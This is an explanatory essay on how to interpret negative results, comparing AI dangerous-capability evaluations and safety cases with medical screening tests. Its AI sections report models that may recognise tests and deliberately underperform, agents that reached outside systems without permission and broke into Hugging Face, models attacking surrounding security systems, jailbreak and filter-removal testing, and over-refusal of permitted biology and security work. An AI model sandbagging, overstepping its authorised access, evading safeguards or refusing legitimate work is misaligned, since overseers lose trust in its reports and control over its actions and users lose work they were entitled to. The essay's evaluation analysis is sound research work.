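Testers can get a partial positive control more easily by running the same model with a much larger token budget. If the model solves a task with 50 million tokens, it can do that task, so testers can count how many such tasks the usual smaller-budget test misses. AISI's experiments already contain the data needed to do this for hacking tasks. This method counts only the misses caused by a small budget, and would not reveal a badly chosen task or a model that underperforms at every budget.

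The same idea would help in trials with people. Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who didn't, but had no third group with help that was sure to be useful, such as an experienced biologist. If people in that group had also seldom finished, the tasks were probably too hard to finish in eight weeks, and the trial could not have shown a benefit from even excellent help. If many had finished, the null result for AI would be much more convincing.

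For the most dangerous capabilities, a positive control would be a hazard. To make one for CB-2, a developer would have to build a model that can replace the world's leading weapons specialists. It could instead hide a harmless skill of similar difficulty in a model, for example in industrial chemistry, and see whether its usual testers find it with their usual methods. The miss rate would reflect errors in elicitation and scoring, but the developer would still have to argue that its weapons tasks represent the real threat.

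## How AI developers and evaluators act on negative results

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions, without knowing how often their evaluations miss a dangerous capability. They also can't safely run the most direct test, which would be to have the model help build a working weapon. So they often test something easier and draw conclusions when the model fails.

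### Rule-out evaluations

A rule-out evaluation is a task that is easier than the dangerous one and that any dangerous model should be able to do. If a model fails it, the evaluators conclude that the model can't do the dangerous task either. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025 about simulated attacks on computer networks. Real networks run more complex software than the simulated ones and resist repeated intrusion, so a model that couldn't break into the simulated networks was unlikely to be much help against real ones.

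Failing an easy test is much more informative than passing it. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a failure lowers that chance to 1.4%, while a pass raises it only to 15%. After a pass, evaluators therefore need a harder test to determine whether the model is dangerous.

Rule-out evaluations stop working as models improve. If 95% of harmless models also passed, failures would be rare and would not change the probability of danger. Developers call such a test saturated. In early 2025, Anthropic declared LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and stopped treating it as a valid rule-out. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the company's autonomy tests are now all saturated, which leaves it relying on impressions.

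How much a negative result reassures also depends on the pass mark. Anthropic once planned to count an AI-research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because a user could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. It later gave its models only one attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, but a 90% chance of failing a single attempt.

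### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that an AI developer could make in one. The simplest is the inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. Its premises are roughly these:

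1. Attackers could cause the harm only by the routes that the developer has considered.
2. On every route, they would need the model to do something that they couldn't do without it.
3. A model that could do this would pass the evaluation.
4. The model failed the evaluation, and it would also fail in real use.

It follows that the model doesn't give attackers what they lack.

Evaluators can test part of the third and fourth premises, for example by raising the token budget to look for an elicitation gap. The second premise seems the weakest because it is about attackers, so no test of the model can confirm it.

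Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends heavily on this premise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), points out that the company changed the threshold from significantly helping people who want novel weapons to replacing scarce, world-leading specialists. He objects that the new wording assumes a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters. A model with poor judgment might be enough for a competent team that needs a lot of technical help but can supply its own strategic judgment.

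Anthropic could answer that a team with enough talent to make up for the model's weaknesses would be dangerous anyway. That is a good answer for a team that already includes a world-leading specialist, but a less convincing one for a team slightly below that level, where a model could make the most difference.

The third premise is also less reliable for AI models than for people. A chemist who can't do an undergraduate experiment won't be able to do an advanced one, but models' abilities are more uneven. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 5 looked slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at virology, although Mythos 5 was stronger overall on the most dangerous tasks.

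A developer can make its safety case less dependent on a claim of inability by adding other arguments. In the section of its August 2026 risk report on misaligned models, Anthropic first claims that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage if they did misbehave. If there were a 10% chance that the first claim was wrong and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail, the chance of both would be 2% if the two were independent. They may not be, since a model with hidden abilities might also be better at evading safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its argument, that models may have stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of being tested than it believes.

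### Two default rules

Evaluations often leave a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous. The developer can then treat the model as safe until someone shows a danger, or as dangerous until someone rules the danger out. These two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

Each rule implies a judgment about how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless precaution. Suppose that proof of either danger or safety means being 95% sure. By the threshold formula, a developer that waits for proof of danger before taking precautions is acting as if a needless precaution were 19 times as bad as a missed danger, while one that takes precautions until it has proof of safety is acting as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a needless precaution. These ratios differ by a factor of 361. If a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous, only the second developer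 would take precautions.

The presumption of safety is reasonable for most software, since few programs could do much harm and restrictions would be a nuisance. It is hard to defend for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people. It also rewards poor testing, because a developer that tests carelessly, or not at all, finds no reason to restrict its product. The precautionary rule keeps restrictions in place until there is evidence of safety, which gives the developer a reason to test but also a reason to accept a weak test as sufficient. The rule's value therefore depends on the standard for ruling out danger.

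Neither rule fits every precaution. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is far less disruptive than a halt to training, so the same 30% risk could justify the filter but not the halt.

### When developers couldn't rule a danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft and misuse. It had tested whether the model could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using expert attackers, long virology tasks and trials of how well people could plan to acquire a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic had not established that the model could provide such help, but could not rule it out. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, remained below the threshold for these safeguards, and released it without them.

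OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. As a precaution, it treated the agent as High in biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's threshold for High.

Neither company later had to find out whether its first precaution had been necessary. The case of GPT-6 Astra is more informative because OpenAI settled that question within weeks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

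OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. OpenAI had not finished testing the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training.

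On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

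A developer using the presumption of safety would have waited for this evidence before tightening its security. Astra would then have been under weaker controls inside the company for those 25 days, even though it already had the capability.

Once OpenAI declared the threshold met, it could no longer use an inability argument for Astra. It released the model because it believed its safeguards were sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added separate filters and reserved the most advanced functions for a small group of testers. The company still depends on a negative result, but the result is now that its own attackers failed to defeat the whole set of safeguards.

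OpenAI made a similar judgment about GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges set by the security company Irregular, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI rated both models Critical despite this result, which it could have presented as a rule-out. On flaws in V8 and Chrome, the new Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for the old version.

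### The negative finding on Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it judged that the model did not reach CB-2. The evidence it gave was mainly a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the company's evaluations, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

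The finding on Opus 5.5 is only about as reliable as the one on Mythos 5.1. If there is a 5% chance that Anthropic wrongly concluded Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold, and Opus 5.5 is almost the same in the relevant ways, then the chance that Opus 5.5 crosses the threshold is also about 5%. That chance doesn't fall much if Opus 5.5 fails the same evaluations for the same reasons.

An outside review by MCNAIR of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with the earlier finding that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but found that the judgment depended on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, in which the model designs RNA sequences, had understated its ability. The model could use up to a million tokens, costing about $50, while MCNAIR estimated that the humans in the comparison had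 two to ten times the resources.

Anthropic describes the margin in words. It had held the judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and Opus 5.5 was slightly different from that model, so the margin was presumably not large. The margin may also depend on where the company set the threshold. Under the older wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, the help that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers might have been enough for a positive result. The newer wording could still be better if a shortage of specialists is what stops people from making novel weapons.

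Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, that tested the model before release. However, the outside confirmation described in the system card's summary is about the automation of AI research. For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, and called this "highly concerning".

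The finding on Opus 5.5 is probably correct, but outsiders have little basis for estimating how likely that is. Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than its confidence in the finding, because the company kept its expanded biological safeguards on the model.

### Which result would have changed the conclusion

Like other test results, a developer's verdict that a model is below a threshold is evidence only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to get the same verdict. Readers can judge this if the developer says in advance which scores would change its conclusion, but many evaluation reports in 2025 did not include this information.

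OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. These results look more like evidence of danger than of safety, but OpenAI did not explain why o3 still fell below the High threshold. Google DeepMind supported a negative finding for Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published numerical thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't say what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

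Scoring rules made the reports even harder to interpret. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then changed it to about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Readers couldn't tell whether this correction mattered unless they knew what score would have been alarming.

Developers can fairly argue that a single cut-off would be misleading, because the tests measure different skills, the experts may notice something that no score captures, and a published pass mark could become a target. These are reasons to use judgment when combining results, but a developer could still describe in advance a pattern of results that would change its mind.

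OpenAI has since become more explicit about some tests. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, as GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of a test of hazardous biological knowledge, for which OpenAI has an indicative threshold of 80%:

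| | Questions refused | Score, refusals not counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

Since the two models have identical weights, the 15-point gap can't come from a difference in underlying knowledge. Astra's refusals had hidden some of its knowledge. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. For GPT-Rosalind-6, this score is 85.0%, which is above the threshold, while the ordinary score is just below it. Counting refusals as correct probably overstates the model's knowledge, but that is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

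The company has not done this for every test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it has no indicative threshold yet for a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran weeks of simulated laboratory work. To test for novel threats, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas from a version of the model without its biological safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. They deliberately used simple prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, so the finding is weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model. OpenAI also withheld the details for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the finding.

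OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High in biology, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't". One of his worries is that they may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

Outside testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards has led to a correction. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. But when the testers switched off the external filters on an early version, the model rarely refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product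 would have missed the weakness.

Hugobowne reports in *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 shifts emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds toward overall assessments of risk, published in regular reports. These reports break the argument into separate claims, so critics can challenge a particular step. But an overall assessment is harder to contradict with a single result.

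### Whether the incidents of 2026 contradicted earlier findings

The clearest reversal in 2026 concerned how models behave rather than what they can do. In July Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as "very low". It raised its rating to "low" after disclosures that AI models had reached outside systems without permission during tests. Critics on LessWrong had already argued that the evidence didn't support "very low" for an earlier model. The incidents weren't the kind of catastrophe the rating covered, so they didn't prove it wrong, but the company evidently thought such a confident rating was no longer justified.

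In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated all its models before Astra below Critical. The attack suggests that such models could do more damage than people had expected, but breaking into one company does not by itself meet the definition of Critical. On 7 August, after the incident had become public, OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

OpenAI used the incident to design a new test, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In late September, the company said it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).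 That decision concerned a different model, so it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these incidents shows a model using a capability its developer had ruled out, though few skilled people are likely to have tested the biological findings.

### What over-caution costs

Precautions on a model affect all its users, almost none of whom are attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic changed the model to reduce false alarms, and it then blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. It still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company was right to lift those blocks, about 85% of the old ones had been unnecessary.

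Opus 5.5 later refused a question about how a plant-derived detergent helps remove human cells from patients' samples, a step in identifying infections by their DNA. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede.im, 2026) reports that five other models, including four with open weights, all answered the same question. The molecular biologist who wrote it scored the best answers at 85%. This is only one question, but it shows how a precaution can inconvenience a researcher without keeping the information from anyone.

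SecureBio measures refusals more systematically, with 542 prompts written by biologists. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October, rising to 57% in early November. Some of these prompts are close to hazardous, and a filter that never blocked them would probably let some dangerous requests through.

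Security researchers face similar drawbacks. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work, and acknowledges that GPT-6.2 is less useful than Astra for permitted security tasks. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, attackers have longer to exploit the remaining flaws, so a precaution can increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

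Developers can reduce these costs by checking who the user is. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a programme through which organisations can apply for relief when Anthropic's safeguards impede their biological research. GPT-Rosalind-6 offers approved laboratories the abilities of GPT-6 Astra with about a third as many refusals on the hazardous-knowledge test. Lowering the cost of precautions raises the cost ratio, so a developer can reasonably keep them on when the risk is lower. But approval takes time, and a student or a small laboratory may not qualify.

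A precautionary rule also produces many unnecessary warnings. If a developer thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, it should restrict a model that has a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though 99 in 100 models at that risk level will turn out to be harmless. Each restriction would still be the right decision, but people who repeatedly hear "we cannot rule it out" about harmless models will probably stop listening.

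Warnings can also lose force when restrictions seem to end abruptly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after it allowed only approved security teams to use a model with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI treated the models differently because it had tightened the default limits on what GPT-6.2 would do. But a bank reading both announcements could easily conclude either that the original danger had been exaggerated or that the company was now ignoring it.

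## How long a negative result stays valid and for whom

A woman can have a healthy cervix on the day of her screening test and develop cancer four years later. Her negative result was correct, but it stopped applying to her when the disease began. An AI model's negative result may likewise stop applying when someone gives the model better tools or trains it further. A correct result can also mislead from the first day if people apply it to a group or a use that nobody tested, as when a doctor trusts a heart scan in a 35-year-old because it works well in 70-year-olds.

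### Interval cancers and the gap between screens

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one due, usually because of symptoms. The test missed some of these cancers and others are new, as in the audit of breast X-rays from northern England. The distinction matters for judging the test, but less for deciding when to screen again, because an earlier second screen might have caught either kind.

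Interval cancers are rare in cervical screening, so researchers also count what the next screen finds, usually CIN3+, which means cancer or the most advanced grade of precancerous change. Rebolj, Cuschieri and colleagues (2022), in *Extension of cervical screening intervals with primary human papillomavirus testing*, followed about 1.3 million women in an English pilot. Some were tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. The rest had cytology, in which a screener looks for abnormal cells under a microscope.

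| | After a negative HPV test | After negative cytology |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 100,000 women a year, ages 24–49 | 1.31 | 2.90 |
| CIN3+ per 1,000 women at the next screen, ages 24–49 (three years later) | 1.21 | 4.52 |
| CIN3+ per 1,000 women at the next screen, ages 50–59 (five years later) | 0.57 | 0.90 |

To turn such figures into a screening interval, Rebolj and colleagues assumed that the health service already accepted the risk left by negative cytology. If the risk after a negative HPV test is lower, women can wait longer before the next one. In ARTISTIC, an English randomised trial, 2.6 women per 1,000 had developed CIN3+ three years after negative cytology. After a negative HPV test, the figure was 0.9 at three years and 2.8 at six, so the risk took almost twice as long to reach the same level. *Long term predictive values of cytology and human papillomavirus testing*,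 which pooled seven studies from six European countries, found a lower risk six years after a negative HPV test (2.7 per 1,000) than three years after negative cytology (5.1 per 1,000).

The UK National Screening Committee relied mainly on ARTISTIC and early results from the pilot when it decided to extend the interval for women under 50 from three years to five. This way of choosing an interval is practical because nobody has to assign a value to a missed cancer. But it relies on the old programme's judgment, so if three years was too long to wait after cytology, the new interval is too long as well.

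A woman's earlier results also affect how long a negative result stays valid. Some women in the pilot tested positive for HPV, had normal cells, and then tested negative a year or two later. At their next routine screen, 5.39 per 1,000 had CIN3+, compared with 1.21 per 1,000 among women who had initially tested negative. Rebolj and colleagues therefore advise keeping these women on a three-year interval. In the Netherlands, women aged 40 or 50 can wait ten years after a negative HPV test. *Risk of cervical precancer among HPV–negative women in the Netherlands* reports that their long-term risk of CIN3+ after a negative test is 2.36%, rather than 0.48%, if the test in the previous round was positive. The higher risk exceeds the 1% that Dutch researchers use as an informal limit.

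### A calcium score of zero

A coronary calcium scan uses CT to measure hardened plaque in the heart's arteries. Scores run from zero, meaning none was found, to more than 1,000. A score of zero is among the strongest negative results in preventive medicine. The review *Coronary artery calcium score* cites a pooled analysis of 29,312 people without symptoms, followed for an average of about four years. Of those with a score of zero, 0.47% had a cardiovascular event, compared with 4.14% of those with any calcium.

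The low risk also lasts. *Determinants of Incident Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Events* (Al Rifai, Blaha and colleagues, 2022) reports on 3,416 Americans with a score of zero who were followed for a median of 16 years. They came from MESA, a long-running study of heart disease in several ethnic groups. Only 189 (5.5%) had a heart attack, a stroke or another major event.

Cardiologists use "warranty period" for the time before a repeat scan is worthwhile. *Warranty Period of a Calcium Score of Zero Comprehensive Analysis From MESA* estimated it from repeat scans of 3,116 participants. By ten years, 53% no longer had a score of zero, though only 8% had a score above 100. The researchers ended the period at the point where one repeat scan in four would find calcium. By that definition, it lasted three to seven years, depending on sex and ethnic group, and was shorter for people with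 diabetes.

The length of the warranty depends heavily on that choice of a quarter as the limit. Takagi, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *Warranty period of a zero coronary artery calcium score in Japanese adults*, used stricter limits of a tenth and a fifth of people having some calcium. Men reached these limits after 2.5 and 4.6 years, and women after 4.0 and 6.0 years.

How long a score stays at zero can also differ from how long the patient stays at low risk. In MESA, smoking had only a small effect on how long the score stayed at zero. But Al Rifai and colleagues found that, with other factors held equal, smokers with a zero score had about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of non-smokers with the same score. A smoker whose second scan also shows zero may therefore still be at considerable risk.

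### People for whom zero is less reassuring

Among MESA participants with a score of zero, most groups had no more than 5 major events per 1,000 people a year. Four groups had more:

| Group, all with a score of zero | Events per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 5.4 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 6.8 |
| Current smokers | 7.3 |
| Diabetes | 8.9 |

American doctors generally consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when a person's ten-year risk reaches 7.5%, or about 7.5 events per 1,000 people a year. Even with a negative scan, smokers are close to that threshold and people with diabetes are above it.

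The American guideline of 2026 takes account of this. A zero score can justify deferring statins in people at low or intermediate risk who have no other cardiovascular conditions, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026). The college's earlier commentary, *Warranty Period of a Calcium Score of Zero* (2021), was more sceptical, arguing that statins are so cheap and safe that middle-aged people with diabetes, high blood pressure or a family history of early heart disease shouldn't use a zero to avoid them. The cost ratio is high when treatment is cheap and safe.

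Age matters most when doctors use the scan to explain symptoms. *Association of Age With the Diagnostic Value of Coronary Artery Calcium Score* (2022) examined 23,759 Danish patients with symptoms suggesting heart disease. All of them also had a more detailed scan that shows narrowed arteries whether or not the plaque has hardened.

| | Under 40 | 70 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a narrowed artery who scored zero | 58% | 5% |
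| Likelihood ratio of a zero score | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Patients scoring zero who had a narrowed artery | 3% | 8% |

The calcium scan misses more than half of the cases in the youngest patients, probably because their plaque hasn't had time to harden. Yet a young patient with a score of zero is less likely to have a narrowed artery than an older patient with the same score, mostly because the disease is rare at her age. The scan result itself lowers the estimate of her risk very little. If she has reasons to suspect heart disease, such as typical chest pain and a strong family history, a zero should do little to reduce her doctor's suspicion.

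A warranty period measured in one population may not apply to another. Takagi and colleagues found that Japanese women kept a zero score for longer than women in any of the MESA groups, while Japanese men fell between Chinese American men and the white and Black men. Some of this difference may come from who returned for a second scan, since participants decided whether to have one and paid for it themselves. The study excluded 1,713 people who never had a second scan, and they were younger and more likely to smoke.

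### AI models that change after the test

An AI model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it again, but users can still get more out of it later through better elicitation or a larger token budget. One method that AISI lists is having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. If someone invents a better method in July, a model that failed a test in January may pass it with the same weights.

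Further training changes the weights themselves, often under the same product name. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack, from first exploring a network to taking it over completely. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

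With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing, a gap at least that wide would appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. April's failure on Cooling Tower was a result for the earlier checkpoint, and within weeks it no longer held for every version of "Mythos Preview".

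Some readers made this kind of mistake with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that people who thought it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from an early version. They were right about that version, but Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the early version of the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. AISI therefore warned that this failure didn't necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. It was equally cautious about the successes, because neither simulation has defenders who respond to an attack, so a model that succeeds in one might still fail against a well-protected company.

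Opus 4.6's result on The Last Ones is still valid for that model with up to 100 million tokens. It doesn't cover later models or runs with more tokens, just as the Hong trial's result for novices applies only to the models of mid-2025.

### Retesting and safety margins

Developers can deal with change by retesting at set intervals and by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, did both. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. The safety margin between the warning level and the dangerous level was a sixfold increase, larger than the gap between tests, so that a model just below the warning level at one test should not reach the dangerous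 level before the next.

In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. In its framework that year, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also calls for safety margins that allow for improvements after the assessment. Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds in February 2026, which makes its safety margin harder to quantify.

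The faster abilities grow, the larger the margin needs to be. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the developer tests its newest model every six months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows 2.4-fold between tests, so the developer should act once a model can do 3.3-hour tasks. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have put the warning level at 4.8 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even 3.3 hours may be too high.

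These doubling times compare each leading model with the ones before it. They suit a developer that keeps training new models, but they don't measure how quickly a fixed model improves as people find better ways to use it.

### Calculating when a result expires

A stress echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. *Long-term outcomes after stress echocardiography in real-world practice*, a British study, treats a negative scan as valid until 5% of patients have had a cardiac event. Patients who already had coronary disease reached that threshold after 4.02 years. Patients without it had still not reached the threshold when follow-up ended at five years.

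The same calculation works for any negative result if someone knows the residual risk *r*, the share of healthy people *h* who develop the condition each year, and the reassurance threshold *T*. After *t* years, the chance that a person is still free of the condition is (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵗ. The result expires when this falls to 1 − *T*, which happens at

*t* = ln[(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *T*)] ÷ −ln(1 − *h*)

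The woman whose blood test left her with a 2.4% risk can be reassured until her risk reaches the threshold for a scan. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless scan, that threshold is 5%. If 1% of healthy women develop the disease each year, her risk reaches 5% after ln(0.976 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 0.01005, or 2.7 years. Subtracting her starting risk from the threshold and dividing by the yearly rate gives 2.6 years, which is close enough for most purposes.

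| Risk just after the test | 0.5% new cases a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect test) | 10.2 years | 5.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.5% | 9.2 years | 4.6 years | 11 months |
| 2.4% | 5.4 years | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| 4% | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 2 months |

If new cases arise quickly, a negative result from even a perfect test is soon out of date, so a clinic would do better to test more often than to buy a more accurate machine.

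The formula assumes that new cases appear at a steady rate, but the real rate may rise. In ARTISTIC, 0.9 women per 1,000 had CIN3+ three years after a negative HPV test. At that pace, the total would have taken 8.7 years to reach 2.6 per 1,000, the level accepted after cytology, but it had passed that level by six years. A programme should therefore be wary of setting an interval longer than the period for which patients have been followed.

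How long a second negative result stays valid depends on whether the test misses the same cases again. Suppose the woman repeats her blood test when her risk reaches 5%, and it is negative again. If the test has an 80% chance of catching each case, including those it missed before, her risk falls to 1.2% and the new result lasts 3.9 years. If it misses all the same cases again, her risk falls only to 3.3% and the result lasts 1.8 years.

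For an AI model, *h* is the chance that some new tool or technique takes it over the danger threshold. Suppose a developer's tests leave a 2% risk that the model is already over that threshold, the reassurance threshold is 5%, and the developer estimates the chance of such an advance at 1% a month. The result then expires after about three months. The 1% is a guess, since nobody has measured the rate, and the risk can also jump in a day if someone fine-tunes the model on dangerous material. A developer should therefore retest whenever the model's training, tools or budget changes substantially, even if the next scheduled test is months away. If the developer has published the weights, it can't stop other people from making those changes or withdraw the model after a bad retest, so its original safety margin has to cover the changes others might make.

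## How people respond to a negative result and how to report one

A negative result can be correct and up to date and still lead to harm if it makes someone careless. For example, a man might keep smoking because his heart scan was clear. Most studies have found little sign that negative results change people's habits. The evidence is less reassuring about how people respond to new symptoms after a negative result.

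### Habits after a negative result

In a 2000 review, Petticrew and colleagues searched 18 databases and screened 6,660 abstracts, but found mostly anecdotes. Eight studies covered the psychological effects of negative results, and only one directly studied people whose negative results were wrong. Among parents of children with Down's syndrome, it compared those who had received a negative prenatal result with those who had declined the test or had not been offered it. Mothers in the first group were more likely to blame others for the birth, and mothers who blamed others tended to have more trouble accepting the child. The overall effect of the false negative result was small.

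In a later review, *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) included only studies with an unscreened comparison group, and found nine. These studies reported 55 measures of perceived risk, worry, health habits and self-rated health, taken from immediately after screening to 11 years later. Most differences were small and few were statistically significant, when chance alone would make about three of 55 significant. The reviewers conclude that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening".

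That is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Cooper and colleagues found a high risk of bias in the studies and considered many of the behaviour measures invalid. Their four outcomes also leave out delay in seeing a doctor about a new symptom, which is probably the most dangerous effect of false reassurance.

*Are people with negative diabetes screening tests falsely reassured?* (Paddison, Eborall and colleagues, 2009), one of the larger individual studies, followed 5,334 adults at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. It compared people who tested negative with similar people at practices that offered no screening. The two groups gave similar answers about their own risk, their health and their intentions to change their habits, both after the first test and up to 15 months later. Just after the test, people with negative results rated their risk relative to other people's slightly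 lower than the unscreened group did, but this difference was gone within six months. The lower rating wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a negative result does mean a lower risk.

A Norwegian trial of bowel screening did find a difference in behaviour. *Impact of colorectal cancer screening on future lifestyle choices* (Larsen, Grotmol and colleagues, 2007) tracked the habits of people aged 50 to 55 over three years. NEJM Clinician reports that the trial randomised 13,961 people, and that about half of them completed questionnaires at both the start and the end. Habits improved in both groups, but generally more in the group without screening. A longer study found that the screening group had also improved less after 11 years. Its first author, Paula Berstad, says in *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted Lifestyle Effect* that the effect is modest and not clinically important,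 though it might matter across a whole population.

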